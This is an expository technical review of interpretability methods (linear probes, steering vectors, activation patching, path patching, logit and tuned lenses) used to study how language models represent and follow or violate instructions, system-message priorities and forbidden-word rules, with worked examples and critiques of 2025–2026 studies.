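Strong steering can garble the text, and a checker may still count garbled text as compliant. In one setting, raw compliance was 27.6 percent, but 98.3 percent of responses were loops of repeated text. The researchers therefore counted only intact responses, though this filter still missed some errors. In one example, the system message required the present tense and the user asked for the past. The steered answer switched to the future tense, and the checker passed it because it found no past-tense verbs.

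The most effective direction was the average of four logistic probes at layer 12, each trained on one of the pairs. It raised compliance to 39.5 percent at α = 5 and 53.0 percent at α = 7, but repetition became severe at α = 10. Used individually, the probes gave only 11 to 26 percent compliance at α = 5. The covariance-corrected direction, which separated the two outcomes best on these four pairs, reached only 15.6 percent.

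Averaging the probes may work because each one captures both what all four conflicts share and details of its own pair, and the details partly cancel. That can't be the whole explanation, because a single probe trained on all the pairs together pointed in nearly the same direction as the average but steered less well. According to Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the pairs with the largest differences in activation dominated that probe.

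The averaged direction also seems unlikely to represent "obey the system message". For lists and opening words, compliance rose in both arrangements. For JSON, compliance reached 85 percent when the system message asked for plain English but stayed near zero when it asked for JSON. Since the unsteered model tends to follow the user, the steered model apparently wrote plain English in both cases. Tense showed the same one-sided pattern. For JSON and tense, steering may have favoured one kind of text regardless of who asked for it.

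### Why good decoding is not control

A perfect probe can give a poor steering direction. In an invented example, an activation has only two numbers. The first is d + n, where d is +1 if the model will follow the system message and −1 if it will follow the user, and n is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 3. The second is n/10. Later layers use only the first number.

A probe that uses only the first number is right 63 percent of the time, because the noise is much larger than the signal. A probe with weights (1, −10), which subtracts ten times the second number from the first, recovers d exactly and is always right. But a push of length 1 in that direction moves the first number by only 0.1 and mostly changes the second, which later layers don't use. The line between the two group averages runs along the first number, so a push of the same length along it is ten times as effective,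 even though that direction makes a bad probe.

In general, if μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two groups and Σ describes how activations vary within a group, the direction that separates the groups best (for bell-shaped groups with the same spread) is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives weight to anything that helps cancel noise, whether or not the model uses it. The plain difference, μ₁ − μ₀, does not include this factor.

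*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a range of directions between these two extremes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. To keep the comparison fair, it adjusted each push so that all of them disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the plain difference than the best probes did. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21 to 64 percent as strongly as the plain difference, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

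This makes a failed steering experiment hard to interpret. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's weights and the plain difference. None produced a consistent change in how often a model answered correctly, although a probe could predict success. The model may not use the information the probe reads, or the steering may have missed the direction that matters. Other properties are easier to control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that the output language could be both read and changed across several model families, at layers that varied by model.

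A successful experiment also needs a control, such as a push of the same size in a random direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction changed how often an OLMo model produced one type of story event by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The effect of the probe's direction was 18 to 34 points larger.

Steering can also create a state that the model never reaches on its own. It can show that changing a layer changes behaviour, but not that this layer normally determines the behaviour. Swapping in activations from a real run comes closer to testing whether the model uses the rule. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) decoded a constraint in both Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, but swapping activations repaired the answers only in Qwen3-14B.

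### Authority, expertise and consensus

An earlier study of Llama-3.1-8B, *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), shows the same gap between reading a conflict and controlling its outcome. Zeng built 120,000 prompts by extending the benchmark from *Control Illusion*, a study of six models that found the system message to be an unreliable source of authority. Some prompts put one instruction in the system message and a conflicting one in the user's message. Others put both in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different standing: a CEO and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority.

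Zeng's probe had three possible labels, since a response might obey the instruction with more authority, the other one or neither. It replaces the single probability with one for each label c:

p_c = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

At the last prompt token, the probes scored above 0.89 on a version of AUROC that pools the three labels. This score can be high even if a classifier ignores the activations. If 80 percent of responses had one label and 10 percent had each of the others, a classifier that always output those frequencies as its probabilities would score 0.85. The change across layers is better evidence that the probes use the activations, because the label frequencies are the same at every layer. The score rose steeply at first and levelled off around layer 10 of 32.

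The probe directions for conflicts with the system message had almost nothing in common with those for the three social conflicts, which resembled each other. So Llama may have no single representation of "the instruction with more authority". Its behaviour also differed between the two kinds of conflict, and it deferred to a claimed majority far more often than to the system message.

Zeng then tried to transfer this deference by steering. The steering direction was the average feed-forward output at layer 12 for majority conflicts minus the average for system conflicts. The test question was "What is the capital of China?", with one message asking for fewer than 5 words and the other for more than 30. Stronger steering shortened the answer whichever message had asked for brevity, so it didn't restore the system message's authority. A random direction of the same magnitude also shortened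 answers in one of the two arrangements. Zeng reads the results, together with other case studies, as a general increase in instruction-following, but a simple tendency towards short answers would produce the same results on this question.

The two averages being subtracted come from prompts that differ in wording and layout as well as in who wins, so the resulting direction contains all those differences. Comparing responses that obeyed the system message with responses that disobeyed it, on similar prompts, would give a direction closer to what Zeng wanted to change.

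### Forbidden concepts remain readable

A probe can also test whether a ban removes the forbidden idea from a model's activations. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested this for 17 concepts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on sentences that contained a concept and similar sentences that didn't, then applied them to prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment." They left some prompts unchanged, added "Include white bear in the description." to some, and added "Do not mention white bear." to others. They excluded responses that broke the ban from the analysis.

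At layer 16, using activations from the tokens associated with the concept, the average probe scores were 0.895 for prompts that requested the concept, 0.829 for prompts that forbade it and 0.260 for prompts that didn't mention it. The order was the same through most of the network. It also held in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT with bans that described the concept without naming it, such as one on "a large white mammal living in arctic regions".

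The model can evidently follow the rule without erasing the concept. This makes sense because it has to represent "Paris" in some form to avoid saying it. A strong trace of "Paris" in the activations is not a sign that the model will break the rule, since all the banned-concept responses in this analysis were compliant.

The gap between 0.829 and 0.260 mostly reflects whether the prompt contains the concept. The ban usually produces a lower score than a request for the concept, except in some early layers. At layer 4, the scores were 0.883 under the ban and 0.873 with the request. At layer 3, measured at the last token of the prompt, they were 0.667 and 0.366.

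The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the second exception. "Do not mention white bear." ends right after the concept, while "Include white bear in the description." has three more words after it. In an early layer, the last token may carry more information about the words next to it. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that their results don't consistently support the stronger claim that forbidding a concept makes it more active than mentioning it. That claim needs evidence from the components that push the answer up or down.

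They also report that the forbidden concept still influences the text. Responses under the ban were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than responses to the bare prompt, with similarity scores of 0.285 and 0.273. But responses under a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, scored 0.297. The increase seems to come from being told to avoid anything at all, and the specific ban left the text further from the concept than the unrelated one did.

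### When the model's own answer is more accurate

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) found a case where a model's activations revealed no more than its answers did. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to avoid five ingredients, including garlic, butter and sugar, without stating the rule in a prompt. The share of dishes for which the model listed none of the five rose from 4 percent to about 90 percent. But when asked to list what it would avoid, the trained model named fewer of the five than the untrained one had.

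A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which of the five ingredients a recipe would leave out. The best version, a small two-layer network, was right 83.8 percent of the time. That is 6.4 points better than guessing the usual outcome for each ingredient, which is right 77.4 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome overall is right 65 percent of the time, but that baseline ignores the large differences between ingredients. Asking the model which ingredients it would personally use predicted its recipes with 87.8 percent accuracy, four points better than the probe.

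Even the probe's 6.4-point margin may have nothing to do with the rule. It came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, whose use depends most on the dish. As Agarwal points out, the probe could be detecting the type of cuisine, since a Scandinavian salmon recipe contains no soy sauce with or without a ban. The labels also show garlic in 81 percent of the recipes, far too many for a model that omits all five ingredients from 90 percent of dishes. The trained rule therefore seems to have had little effect on the recipes used for the probe.

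The model may have predicted better than the probe because listing the ingredients it would use is a short version of writing the recipe, so the same computation could produce both. The probe had to predict from one token at one layer. In other cases, a probe can do better than the model. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on activations and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' own answers did, especially for less common statistics.

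When the rule is stated in the prompt, the researcher can ask the model about it before training any probe, since asking takes little work. The researcher can keep "Do not say Paris." and replace the question about France with "Which word are you not allowed to say?" A correct answer shows that the model can connect the ban with the word, but not that it does so when the question is about France. A probe is still needed to test that.

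## Locating where the rule takes effect by swapping activations

In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how much the output changes. This is a more direct test of whether the answer depends on the rule than a probe or a steering vector.

### The basic experiment

The method needs two prompts whose tokens line up, such as the versions of the Paris prompt with "Do not say Paris." and "You may say Paris." One experiment then takes three passes through the model, as *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting such methods for non-experts, explains:

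1. Run the prompt with the prohibition and store the residual stream at one layer and one token, such as "Paris".
2. Run the prompt with the permission and record the logit difference, "Paris" minus "Lyon".
3. Run the permission prompt again, but overwrite the residual stream at the same layer and token with the stored vector. The later layers then compute as usual.

If D stands for the logit difference, the share of the rule's effect that the patch reproduces is

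share = (D_permission − D_patched) / (D_permission − D_prohibition)

A share of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a share of 1 means it had the same effect as changing the words of the prompt. Overwriting an activation with itself should give exactly 0, so doing this is an easy way to check the code for errors. Rana, who patched 250 prompts with forbidden words one layer at a time, ran this check.

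*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites variants of the method going back to 2019. Other papers call it causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis. A well-known 2022 version created its second run by adding random noise to the prompt's embeddings. This version has become less common, partly because the noise sometimes doesn't disrupt the model.

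The researcher can choose what to trace by choosing the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from the same sentence in Italian shows where the model represents the language, while activations from "The Louvre is in" show where it represents the landmark. Switching off a component would disturb both at once. For the Paris prompt, activations from "You may say Paris." show where the model distinguishes a ban from a permission, and those from "Do not say Rome." show where it represents which word is banned.

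### A sweep over tokens and layers

Researchers usually repeat the experiment for many tokens and layers. In the invented example below, a 32-layer model has a logit difference of 3.0 with the permission and 0.5 with the prohibition. Each cell gives the logit difference after copying one part of the prohibition run into the permission run.

| Tokens patched | After layer 2 | After layer 12 | After layer 22 | After layer 32 |
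|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not" (over "You may") | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "Paris" in the rule | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| "is" at the end | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

After layer 2, nearly all the usable information about the ban is still at "Do not". After layer 12, patching "Paris" reproduces (3.0 − 1.0) / 2.5 = 80 percent of the effect, and after layer 22, patching "is" reproduces 76 percent. The information moves from "Do not" to the banned word and then to the end of the prompt, the same route Zhou and colleagues found for simple negation.

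The first and last layers in such a table are less informative than the middle ones. Before the first layer, overwriting "You may" with "Do not" is the same as changing the words, so it must have the full effect. Overwriting the stream at the final token, "is", after the last layer must also have the full effect, because that stream alone determines the logits. Any model that responds to the rule should therefore show strong effects at the rule in the earliest layers and at the final token in the last layers.

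The logit difference stays above zero in every cell, so the model answers "Paris" every time. A researcher who only counted changed answers would conclude that the rule had no effect anywhere.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching traces only the difference between two prompts, so this comparison also misses whatever favours "Paris" equally in both runs. That may be the main reason the model breaks the rule. Keeping the ban and changing "France" to "Italy" would trace the influence of the question instead.

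### Restoring the rule's effect and removing it

The experiment above restores the rule's effect in a run that lacks it. A researcher can also copy activations from the permission run into the prohibition run, which removes part of the effect. The standard names are denoising for restoring a behaviour and noising for disrupting it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give very different results.

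Suppose two attention heads carry the ban to "is", where a later feed-forward layer lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.5. The layer may lower it if either head carries the ban, or only if both do. The researcher patches only one head.

| Experiment | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the effect in the permission run | 3.0 → 0.5 | 3.0 → 3.0 |
| Remove the effect from the prohibition run | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 3.0 |

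If either head alone can enforce the ban, removing one has no effect because the other still carries the ban. Restoring just one head also has no effect when both are needed, because the other still carries the permission. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could therefore miss a head that matters.

A successful restoration doesn't show the whole route either. Restoring the feed-forward layer's output would bring back the full effect even though both heads still carry the permission, because the stored output reflects what the heads carried in the prohibition run. Removal identifies the heads as well as the feed-forward layer when both heads are needed.

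### Choosing a measure and a level of detail

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures when results disagree. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component that promotes "Paris" changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever its starting value, while its effect on the probability varies much more. Adding 2 to the logit of "Paris" raises its probability by 38 percentage points if it starts at 50 percent, but by less than one point if it starts at 99 percent.

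The logit difference can also be misleading. A patch that simply damages the model may leave "Paris" and "Lyon" about equally unlikely, so the difference falls from 3.0 towards zero, just as it would if the patch had restored the ban. Looking at the two logits separately makes such damage easier to notice. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found, in models with up to 6 billion parameters, that different measures and different ways of altering the prompt could lead to different interpretations.

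It makes sense to start with the whole residual stream and look at smaller parts only where it shows an effect. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so a 15-token prompt requires 480 runs to test every layer and token and 15,360 to test every head at every token. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of replacing an activation a as

change in D ≈ (a_source − a_base) · ∂D/∂a

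The gradient ∂D/∂a measures how fast the logit difference changes with each number in the activation. One backward pass through the model computes it for every component. An estimate based on this gradient assumes that the logit difference changes in proportion to the patch, so the researcher should confirm the largest effects with real patches.

### Following one connection

An ordinary patch affects every later component that uses the changed activation. Path patching lets the change reach the output through only one chosen component. In the invented sweep, copying the stream at "Paris" after layer 12 lowered the logit difference by 2.0. To measure how much of that effect passes through one attention head at "is", the researcher repeats the patch and stores only that head's output. They then run the permission prompt again, replacing the head's output with the stored one and changing nothing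 else. If the logit difference falls by 1.4, the head transmits about 70 percent of the effect.

The change may still have reached the head indirectly, through other components between layer 12 and the head. Holding those components at their original values in the first of the two runs leaves only the direct connection.

Path patching can distinguish between explanations that ordinary patching cannot. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B strengthens or weakens that effect. Patching either component changes the output in both cases, but patching just the direct path from A to the output changes it only in the second.

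### Where an instruction takes effect in Llama models

Pola and Balasubramanian used their patching experiments on Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters to measure the depth at which a model no longer depends on an instruction's own words. In one pair of prompts, both list "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", but the base prompt B asks for "glyph" and the source prompt S asks for "fruit". At layer ℓ, the experiment replaces the residual stream h at a chosen set of tokens M:

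h̃ᵢ(ℓ) = hᵢ(ℓ) from S if token i is in M, and hᵢ(ℓ) from B otherwise

The flip rate is the share of the N prompt pairs in which the patched model gives the source prompt's answer, y_S:

flip rate(ℓ, M) = (1/N) Σₙ 1[argmax_y p(y | patched run n) = y_S,n]

The bracket counts as 1 if the most probable answer is y_S and as 0 otherwise.

The researchers looked for the depth at which patching the instruction word stops flipping the answer. They fitted two flat lines to the curve of flip rates across layers, one on each side of a break, and chose the break with the smallest total squared error. They call the last layer before the break the onset. If the flip rates in six layers were 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05, the onset would be layer 4. This procedure returns an onset even for a curve that declines smoothly, so the onset alone doesn't show that the flip rate fell sharply, though it did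 in the Llama curves.

The onset was at about the same depth when the task had two steps, such as looking up a field and returning the first letter of its value. Pola and Balasubramanian interpret this onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. But the drop shows only that the information has moved to other tokens, where it could remain unused for several more layers.

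As a control, the researchers patched tokens from the part of the prompt that lists the facts, and the flip rate was zero in every layer. But in their example prompts, these tokens come before the instruction and are identical in both versions. Attention cannot carry information backwards, so the activations there are identical too, and swapping them changes nothing. The control can catch programming errors, but it can't rule out that any large disturbance at the instruction word would flip the answer. The answers flipped to the source prompt's answer rather than to a random word, which is better evidence against that possibility.

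Patching the last token before the answer takes effect at later layers and works less well, perhaps because, as Pola and Balasubramanian suggest, the model moves the instruction there late and in compressed form. The weaker effect is surprising because overwriting the residual stream at that token after the final layer should reproduce the source prompt's answer every time. The weakness may depend on which token and layers the experiment covered.

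The prompts supplied all the facts needed, and the models followed the instructions. To apply the method to a violated prohibition, a researcher would have to measure the change in logit difference instead of the flip rate, because the model may answer "Paris" in both runs.

### Knowledge, symmetry, routing and repair

Patching can also test whether a model that seems to ignore a requirement has the relevant information but fails to use it. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman examine requirements that the prompt doesn't state. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there.

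The study uses 100 scenarios in four versions. The active version contains the hidden constraint. The removed version changes the situation so that the constraint no longer applies, for example by changing the purpose of the trip to buying a gift card. The explicit version adds a sentence that states the constraint, and the control version adds a neutral sentence of similar length. Qwen3-14B answered 76 percent of the active prompts and 77 percent of the removed ones correctly. GPT-OSS-20B answered 77 and 87 percent correctly.

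The researchers set four conditions and tested them on both models, using the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

| Condition | Requirement | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A probe distinguishes active from removed prompts with more than 80% accuracy | 94.5% (layer 27) | 88.0% (layer 20) |
| Symmetry | The probe's accuracy differs by at most 5 points between prompts with and without the constraint | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
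| Routing | The probe's output has a correlation of at least 0.30 with the preference for the correct answer | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair, active prompts | A patch raises the preference for the correct answer by more than 1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Repair, removed prompts | The same patch changes the preference by at most 1 nat | −0.84 | +0.03 |

For the repair test, the researchers copied the last token's activation from the explicit prompt, at the layer where the probe worked best, to the last token of the active or removed prompt. They then measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting wrong one. This difference is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so an increase of 6.38 nats multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 590.

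Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that both models represent the constraint but fail to route it into their decision. In their view, the patch supplies the missing information to Qwen3-14B, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B the information is readable but the model does not use it to compute its answer.

The routing scores do not explain this difference. Both models scored below the requirement at the patched layer, and the model that the patch could not repair had the higher score there, and reached 0.302 at its best layer. The correlation may also be a poor measure of routing. The probe's output should be high when the constraint applies and low when it doesn't, but a model that handles both cases well prefers the correct answer in both. If the calculation pools active and removed prompts, a model that used the constraint perfectly would have a correlation near zero.

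### Did the patch carry the constraint or the answer?

The patch overwrites everything in the stream at the last token, including any answer that has begun to form there. Qwen3-14B answers 94 percent of the explicit prompts correctly, and by layer 27 of 40 the stream may already favour "drive". Copying the stream into the active prompt could then transfer that answer without the model having to use the constraint. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, a study of instructions planted by attackers, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise treat their most effective layer as a useful place to intervene, not as the place where the model first decides.

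The removed prompts provide some evidence that the patch doesn't simply transfer the answer. The correct choice in those prompts is to walk, so a patch that just inserted "drive" should have sharply reduced the preference for walking. That preference fell by only 0.84 nats, so the patch's effect seems to depend on the rest of the prompt.

But the removed prompts may differ from the active ones in more than the constraint. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 100 such pairs from the benchmark the repair study draws on. Only 4 met their standard for a minimal change, and the two versions differed in length by 10.2 words on average. An activation from one version may fit poorly into the other just because the wording differs. These differences could also help the probe distinguish the two versions, so its 94.5 percent accuracy may overstate how well the model represents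 the constraint itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues also built 100 closely matched pairs and suggest repeating the patching on pairs like these.

A more decisive test would patch in an activation from a prompt that has the same answer for a different reason, such as whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop 40 kilometers away. If that activation raises the preference for "drive" in the car wash prompt just as much, the patch probably carries the decision. If only activations from prompts with the hidden constraint work, the patch more likely carries the constraint. The repair study mentions a control with shuffled source prompts but reports no results from it.

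The average effect also doesn't show how many mistakes the patch corrected. Qwen3-14B's preference for the correct answer already averaged 1.40 nats before patching, so part of the increase to 7.78 may have come from prompts that the model already answered correctly.

### What the failed repair leaves open

The single-layer patch failed in GPT-OSS-20B, but Li, Krishnan and Padman acknowledge that patching several layers might succeed. The experiment changed only one token at one layer, so attention heads in the remaining layers could still collect information about the trip from earlier tokens, which the patch left untouched.

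It would also help to know how strongly the model preferred the correct answer on the explicit prompts at the same position. If that preference was no stronger than on the active prompts, even a perfect patch could not have increased it. This is possible because GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model and normally writes intermediate text before its answer, so the scores of the answer words immediately after the prompt may be a poor predictor of its eventual choice. At this point, its average preference for the correct answer was only 0.49 nats on active prompts and 0.05 on removed ones.

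A different measurement shows that the constraint does affect this model. Li and colleagues added the word "Final:" after the prompt to elicit an immediate answer, then compared trips to a car wash with trips to a coffee shop at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. In GPT-OSS-20B, the preference for walking was lower for the car wash than for the coffee shop by an average of 2.0 in log-odds. The model still preferred walking at short distances because that preference was stronger to begin with. The constraint therefore seems to reach the answer but be outweighed. But the comparison measures only behaviour, so it can't show which components carry the constraint.

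### Violations that develop over many tokens

When the forbidden word could appear anywhere in a long answer, the choice that leads to it often comes earlier than the token just before it. Suppose a model has to describe France without saying "Paris" and writes "Its capital is Paris." After "Its capital is", almost any other continuation would be strange, so the choice that led to the violation may have been the word "capital".

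One way to find that choice is to cut the answer off after each token, let the model finish it many times, and count how often "Paris" appears. It might appear in 10 percent of completions before "Its capital", 65 percent after it, and 97 percent after "is". The largest increase shows where to patch first. The researcher then gives the model the same partial answer under both the prohibition and the permission, so that the tokens still line up. Here, the logit difference should compare "capital" with another plausible word, such as "population".

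Violations may also begin abruptly in long conversations. In a small exploratory analysis of 26 dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 20 of the 21 that eventually broke their instruction showed a sharp change in activations, most often around turn 10. The analysis recorded activations only every five turns, so a change spread over several turns could look sudden. It also included no interventions, so it provides a hypothesis that could be tested by patching but no evidence about what causes the violations.

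Patching a single earlier token can miss the source of the decision, even when researchers have chosen the right moment in the answer. Ma and Rui (2026) studied this problem with rhyming couplets in *Where's the Plan?* They gave models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and replaced activations at either its last word or the line break after it with those from a line ending in "fear". They then measured how often the second line rhymed with "fear".

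In the Qwen3 models, patching the last word at the best single layer had little or no effect at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but it produced the new rhyme 48 percent of the time at 4 billion and 74 percent at 32 billion. The effect looks like it grows more gradually with model size when the patch covers every layer, with rates of 1, 15 and 42 percent in the three smallest models. A very small model may rarely rhyme, so no patch could change its rhyme. The size at which patching starts to work also varies by family, since patching one layer worked 66 percent of the time in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

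Patching the line break had almost no effect in any Qwen3 model, although a probe could read information about the coming rhyme there in the largest one. The models apparently kept using the original rhyme word as they wrote. The exception was Gemma-3-27B, where patching the last word stopped working around layer 30 and patching the line break began to work, reaching 63 percent at layer 33. In the two models that Ma and Rui checked, replacing the last word's activations with zeros or with activations from an unrelated sentence had almost no effect, so the effect of patching the last word was not due to disturbance alone.

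A ban on a word could work in either way. If the model attends to the rule's tokens at every step, patching only the last token of the prompt may change nothing even though the rule still affects the answer. It is safer to start by patching all the rule's tokens in every layer, and then narrow down which tokens and layers matter.

Several components at one token can also share the effect. In Gemma-3-27B, no single attention head had a measurable effect at the line break, and patching the top three together did almost nothing. Patching five together produced the new rhyme 46 percent of the time. With path patching, which passed on only what those five heads had collected from the last word, the rate was 57 percent, close to the 63 percent from replacing the whole stream. The jump from three heads to five may partly come from how the effect was measured, because a head can make a new rhyme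 more likely without changing the word the model writes.

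## A worked case of a model told not to say a word

Rana's study of forbidden words combines several of these methods on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers numbered 0 to 27. Rana posted it in January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected version on November 26. The two versions give different explanations of why the model obeys some bans and breaks others.

### The prompts and the two probabilities

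Each of the 2,500 prompts has one expected word. Some are idioms with a gap, such as "By the ____", where the expected word is "book". Others test facts from Wikidata, such as currencies and chemical symbols, or everyday knowledge ("You use scissors to ____ paper"). GPT-5.2 wrote the rest, which are looser completions, so that the set would also include words of middling probability.

Rana forbade the expected word with a rule such as "Do not use the word 'book' in your answer" and sampled 16 answers to each prompt, or 40,000 in total. Rana calls the word's baseline probability, P0, the semantic pressure, because it measures how strongly the question alone favours the word. The suppression from the rule is P0 − P1, where P1 is the word's probability with the rule in place.

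### How well the pressure predicts violations

The corrected version fits this curve to the answers:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P0)

Here p is the chance of a violation, and σ is the logistic function. At P0 = 0.1 the sum in brackets is −2.67, which gives p = 6.5 percent. At P0 = 0.9 it is −0.47, which gives 38.6 percent. The observed rates were 5 percent in the lowest band of P0 and 44 percent in the highest, so the curve seems too flat.

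The mismatch probably comes from using 0.1 and 0.9 to stand for the two bands. In the January version, 1,193 of the 2,500 prompts had a P0 below 0.2, and 916 had a P0 of at least 0.8. If most of these are close to 0 or 1, the better comparison is with the curve's values at 0 and 1, which are 5.0 and 45.3 percent.

It also means the fit depends mainly on two large clusters of prompts. The other 391 prompts fell into three middle bands, and their violation rates in January were almost identical, at 20.1, 20.4 and 20.8 percent. Over the same range, the corrected curve rises from about 11 percent at P0 = 0.3 to 27 percent at P0 = 0.7. There is strong evidence that violations become more common as P0 rises, but weaker evidence for this particular curve.

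Even at the highest pressure, the model obeys the rule more than half the time, which requires the rule to have a large effect. If P0 is 0.99, the rule has to lower the word's log-odds by 4.6 just to bring P1 down to one half. It is harder to explain why the rule lowers the log-odds enough on some prompts but not on others with the same P0.

The January figures suggest that the chance of a violation differs a great deal between prompts. In the highest band, the violation rate was 46.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of ±2.8 points. If all 916 prompts had the same chance of a violation, their 14,656 answers would have given an interval of only ±0.8 points. The wider interval implies a correlation of about 0.7 between answers to the same prompt, so the answers give only about as much precision as 1,200 independent ones. Most prompts must have produced a violation nearly every time or almost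 never.

The sampling method probably exaggerates this. Rana used top-p sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90 percent. The model therefore always outputs "book" when its probability is 95 percent, and never does when another word has 92 percent, so the violation rate on a prompt can differ from P1. The corrected version accounts for the correlation by resampling whole prompts, which gives a 95 percent interval of 2.53 to 3.01 for the slope.

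### Reading the layers with the logit lens

To see where violations and compliant answers part ways, Rana used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The lens treats the residual stream after an intermediate layer ℓ as if it were the final one:

logits(ℓ) = W_U · norm(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the stream at one token after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Doing this at every layer gives a series of provisional answers. In GPT-2, the early answers were often nonsense or words of roughly the right type, and the later ones gradually approached the model's actual output.

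This isn't guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, which would make the readings meaningless. *interpreting GPT* suggests that transformers avoid this because each layer only adds to the stream, so vectors tend to keep the same meaning from one layer to the next unless training favors a change.

On Rana's prompts, the readings for the forbidden word separate in layers 22 to 27, the last six, where the word rises further in violations than in compliant answers. The lens shows only when a decision becomes readable as a next word, so these readings don't establish that the model decides in those layers. One of the examples in *interpreting GPT* is a text that contains the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the readings only in the last layers. The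 model must have kept some record of the word before that, in a form the lens couldn't read. It may well do the same with a word that the rule forbids.

Results from other models show how much the logit lens can miss. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gives nothing interpretable before layer 21 on the passage shown in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The tuned lens, which first passes the stream through a small correction trained for each layer, gives sensible words much earlier. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also finds the logit lens's top predictions in early layers hard to trust, since most of them are uncommon tokens. A flat curve before layer 22 is therefore weak evidence that violations and compliant answers don't yet differ in those layers.

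The tuned lens is not an ideal replacement. Its training rewards it for matching the model's final output, and Barez and colleagues warn that it may hide intermediate steps as a result. A third method, the Jacobian lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. It multiplies the stream by a matrix before decoding it:

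logits(ℓ) = W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ))

The matrix J(ℓ) describes how a small change in the stream at layer ℓ changes the final stream at the same token and later ones, averaged over a thousand ordinary texts. The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) is the identity matrix. In the Claude models, the two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers and diverged in earlier ones. If the same holds for Qwen, Rana's readings in layers 22 to 27 are sound, and the earlier ones need checking. That check would take little work, because *jspace-lenses* provides ready-made matrices for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

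### What the last layer adds

The lens shows the running total, while direct logit attribution shows what each component adds to it. For a component with output c, the share of the forbidden word's logit is:

share = w · (g ⊙ c) / r

Here w is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. The other two symbols come from the final normalisation, where g is a fixed list of multipliers, one for each number in the vector (⊙ means multiplying number by number), and r is the overall size of the final stream in that run. Rana's averages for layer 27 are as follows.

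| Part of layer 27 | Violations | Compliant answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | +12.4 | +9.7 | +2.7 |
| Attention | −0.8 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Together | +11.6 | +8.5 | +3.1 |

When the model breaks the rule, the feed-forward part pushes the forbidden word up more, and attention pushes it down less, than when it complies. All else equal, an extra 3.1 logits would multiply the word's odds by about 22. That would raise a probability of 5 percent to 54 percent, enough to turn a compliant answer into a likely violation.

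But the shares describe one word's logit, and the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If the feed-forward part added 12.4 to every token in the vocabulary, the probabilities wouldn't change at all. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a single logit can pick up components that raise many tokens together. This may be happening here, since the layer pushes the forbidden word up by 9.7 even in compliant answers. Measuring the forbidden word against the strongest permitted one would remove whatever the two have in common.

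Keeping r fixed seems to be a smaller problem. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared this kind of attribution with path patching, which lets the normalisation respond to the change. The two methods gave effects of different sizes but led to the same conclusions.

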